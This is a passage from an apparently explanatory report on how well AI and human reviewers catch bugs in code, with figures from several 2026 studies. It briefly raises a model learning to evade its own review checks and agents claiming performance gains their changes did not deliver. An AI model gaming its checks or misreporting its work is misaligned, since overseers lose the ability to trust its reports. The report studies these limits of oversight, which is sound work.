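| Time saved if correct | 300 | 2 |
| Time to check | 20 | 3 |
| Time lost to a false alarm | 30 | 5 |
| Value | 120 − 20 − 18 = 82 | 1.9 − 3 − 0.25 = −1.35 |

The reviewer should show the warning about deleted records even though it is probably wrong, and omit the spelling mistake even though it is almost certainly real. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

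Checking a comment takes longer when the evidence is spread across a project. If the programmer needed two hours instead of 20 minutes to check the warning about deleted records, its value would fall to 120 − 120 − 18 = −18 minutes, and the reviewer should leave it out. A reviewer can shorten the programmer's check by doing some of the work itself, for instance by running the code and including an input that makes it fail.

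The rule is meant for comments that interrupt a person. When OpenAI trains a model to write code, automatic checks review its attempts, so a false alarm wastes nobody's time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore tolerate more false alarms during training to catch as many mistakes as possible. They warn that a model trained too hard to pass these checks could learn to write overly cautious code.

### Testing reviewers on issues that someone already found

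To measure catch rates, Trębacz and colleagues collected issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed as real. They then ran a newer reviewer on the same code with different limits on its computation. The newer reviewer found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Its catch rate also fell faster on Codex's code as its computation was reduced.

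The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may overlook mistakes it tends to make. But the issues in Codex's code may simply have been harder to find. Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

This test, like any built from previously caught bugs, leaves out the bugs that the earlier reviewer missed. A company could therefore see its catch rate rise while bugs that all its reviewers overlook keep accumulating.

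Yang and colleagues' results suggest how much easier the known issues are to catch. The team used two kinds of bug from open-source projects, those that human reviewers caught before the merge and those that people found only afterwards. The 79.6% catch rate mentioned earlier, for Claude Opus 5 with five comments, covers only the bugs caught in review. Its rate for the bugs found later was 64.2%. The two kinds may differ in other ways, and neither includes bugs that nobody has found yet.

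Yang and colleagues also write that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The 50% comes from how the researchers chose the bugs, 500 that human reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed, so it isn't a measured catch rate. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught. Adding them assumes that people would catch the same bugs if they worked alongside an agent, which the experiments on assisted reviewers give reason to doubt.

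Catch rates vary widely between tests. Pereira and colleagues tested review agents on 584 changes with one known defect each, and the strongest agents detected about a third of the defects. In another group's test, Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, detected 8.1%. The two groups used different agents, bugs and scoring rules, and neither tested agent-written changes separately.

### AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches

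Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested reviewers on 90 patches (sets of edits) that agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests, but they could not see the stricter tests.

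| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) | 2, 2 and 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) | 2, 3 and 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) | 2, 7 and 4 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 83.3% of these patches would be correct without review, compared with 91.2% of those accepted by Opus at high effort.

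In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer's comments described the defect that made it wrong. At high effort, Opus rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches, a catch rate of 55% by verdict. Its comments described the defect in 36 of the 55 (22 it rejected and 14 it accepted), a catch rate of 65% by the definition in the CriticGPT study.

Some of these acceptances may have been right, because tests can check for more than the task requires, as OpenAI found when it audited coding benchmarks. For 6 of the 55 wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' experiment, the reported problem clearly required what the stricter test checked, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those 6. For 32 others, the problem did not seem to require what the test checked.

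However, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models the study evaluated, made those judgements about the tests. Claude models also decided which comments named the defect, and no person checked either set of results. An AI agent wrote the analysis code and the first draft of the paper. Two of the three authors belong to Trust My Bot, a project whose software reviews code in this way.

The sample is also small, so rejecting 2 of 35 correct patches is consistent with a true rejection rate from about 2% to 19%. Django is a public project, and Opus could reproduce many of the official fixes from memory. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 31% when it could recall only part of it. Shen and colleagues suggest it may have compared patches with the fix it remembered instead of checking them. The problems whose fixes it remembered might also have been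 harder to review.

### AI reviewers and rules from outside the code

A reviewer can read an entire project and still not know the rule that the code is supposed to follow. Zietsman (2026) planted mistakes of this kind in short Python functions. One of them had the same effect as this:

```python
def reserve_minutes(engine):
    return 45 if engine == "jet" else 30
```

The function gives the minutes of spare fuel that an aircraft must carry. Under international aviation rules, the correct values are 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft, but nothing in the code shows that they are the wrong way round. Four AI reviewers checked this function and four others, five times each:

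| Rule that the function broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserve | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit of a ship's number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

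Claude reviewed the fuel function five times and each time described the swapped values as the official rule. All four reviewers missed the mistake with diagnosis codes every time, so adding more of these reviewers would not have helped. Claude caught all five textbook mistakes in an earlier set, such as a loop that stops one step too soon.

Small hints in the code can also change the results. Amazon Q caught the gas trading bug in all five reviews when the code included an unused import that hinted at the answer, but in two after Zietsman removed the import. In another set, the functions' descriptions stated the correct rules, so a reviewer only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman rewrote the descriptions and reran the test.

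These results cover five chosen bugs, and repeating a review five times doesn't add bugs to the sample. Every function had a bug, so the experiments can't measure the false-alarm rate. Zietsman discloses that Claude also proposed the experimental design.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass the tests

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, know many of these unwritten rules. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks (METR, 2026). The agents used models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

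The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the approval rate for agents' patches by 0.68. If maintainers approve 34% of an agent's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or was badly written, so the rejections don't show that half of those patches had bugs. Maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, which means that many verdicts must depend on taste or on standards that have changed since. Calculating a catch rate from these verdicts would require a separate record of each patch's bugs.

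The conditions also differed from everyday review. The maintainers could not use the projects' automated tests, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. Human contributors normally revise their work after criticism, but the agents had no chance to do so. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

The human-written patches for these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about changes that are too long to read closely. An earlier study by METR (2025) used 18 tasks whose human-written solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% (±19 points) of them. METR also had its own staff, rather than maintainers, check whether the agent's changes had adequate tests, documentation and code quality.

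### Bugs that appear after a merge

Maintainers merged about 71% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests studied in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), but a merge doesn't prove that anyone examined the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people who do get involved often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently.

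*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to have made software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Of 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so passing those tests was no evidence that the change worked.

Researchers can also count how many merged changes later need a fix, as a rough measure of what got through review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would.

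*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, traced each fixed bug back to the change that had introduced it and found no higher risk for agents' changes. Both methods count only bugs that someone noticed and fixed, so a project whose users rarely report problems will seem to have good reviewers.

### What reviewers report about their own work

In surveys, many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a study from the University of Saskatchewan, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests from people and from AI. Of these, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI's pull requests less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving one. If part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% said they would block a pull request from AI, compared with 19.4% for one from a person.

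They also said they relied less on tests for AI-written code. When asked what most often convinces them to approve a change, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behavior for human-written code, compared with 23.8% for AI-written code. For AI-written code, 55.2% said they had to be able to reason through the critical cases themselves. This would be sensible, since code can pass its tests and still be wrong, but reviewers may not do what they report. In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, an AI label made no detectable difference to reviews.

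Other surveys suggest that many people don't read the code closely. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% of 116 developers said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Nearly all (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. That figure doesn't give a catch rate, because a developer who missed one bug in a thousand would answer the same way as one who missed half.

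Companies that sell tools for checking code sponsored or ran several of the surveys about workload. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In that survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers and also concluded that checking code had become a bottleneck. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but the university survey found similar complaints about the size and number of AI-written changes.

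In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Just 22% said their organizations tracked the defects that reach production, so most have no record of the bugs their reviewers missed.
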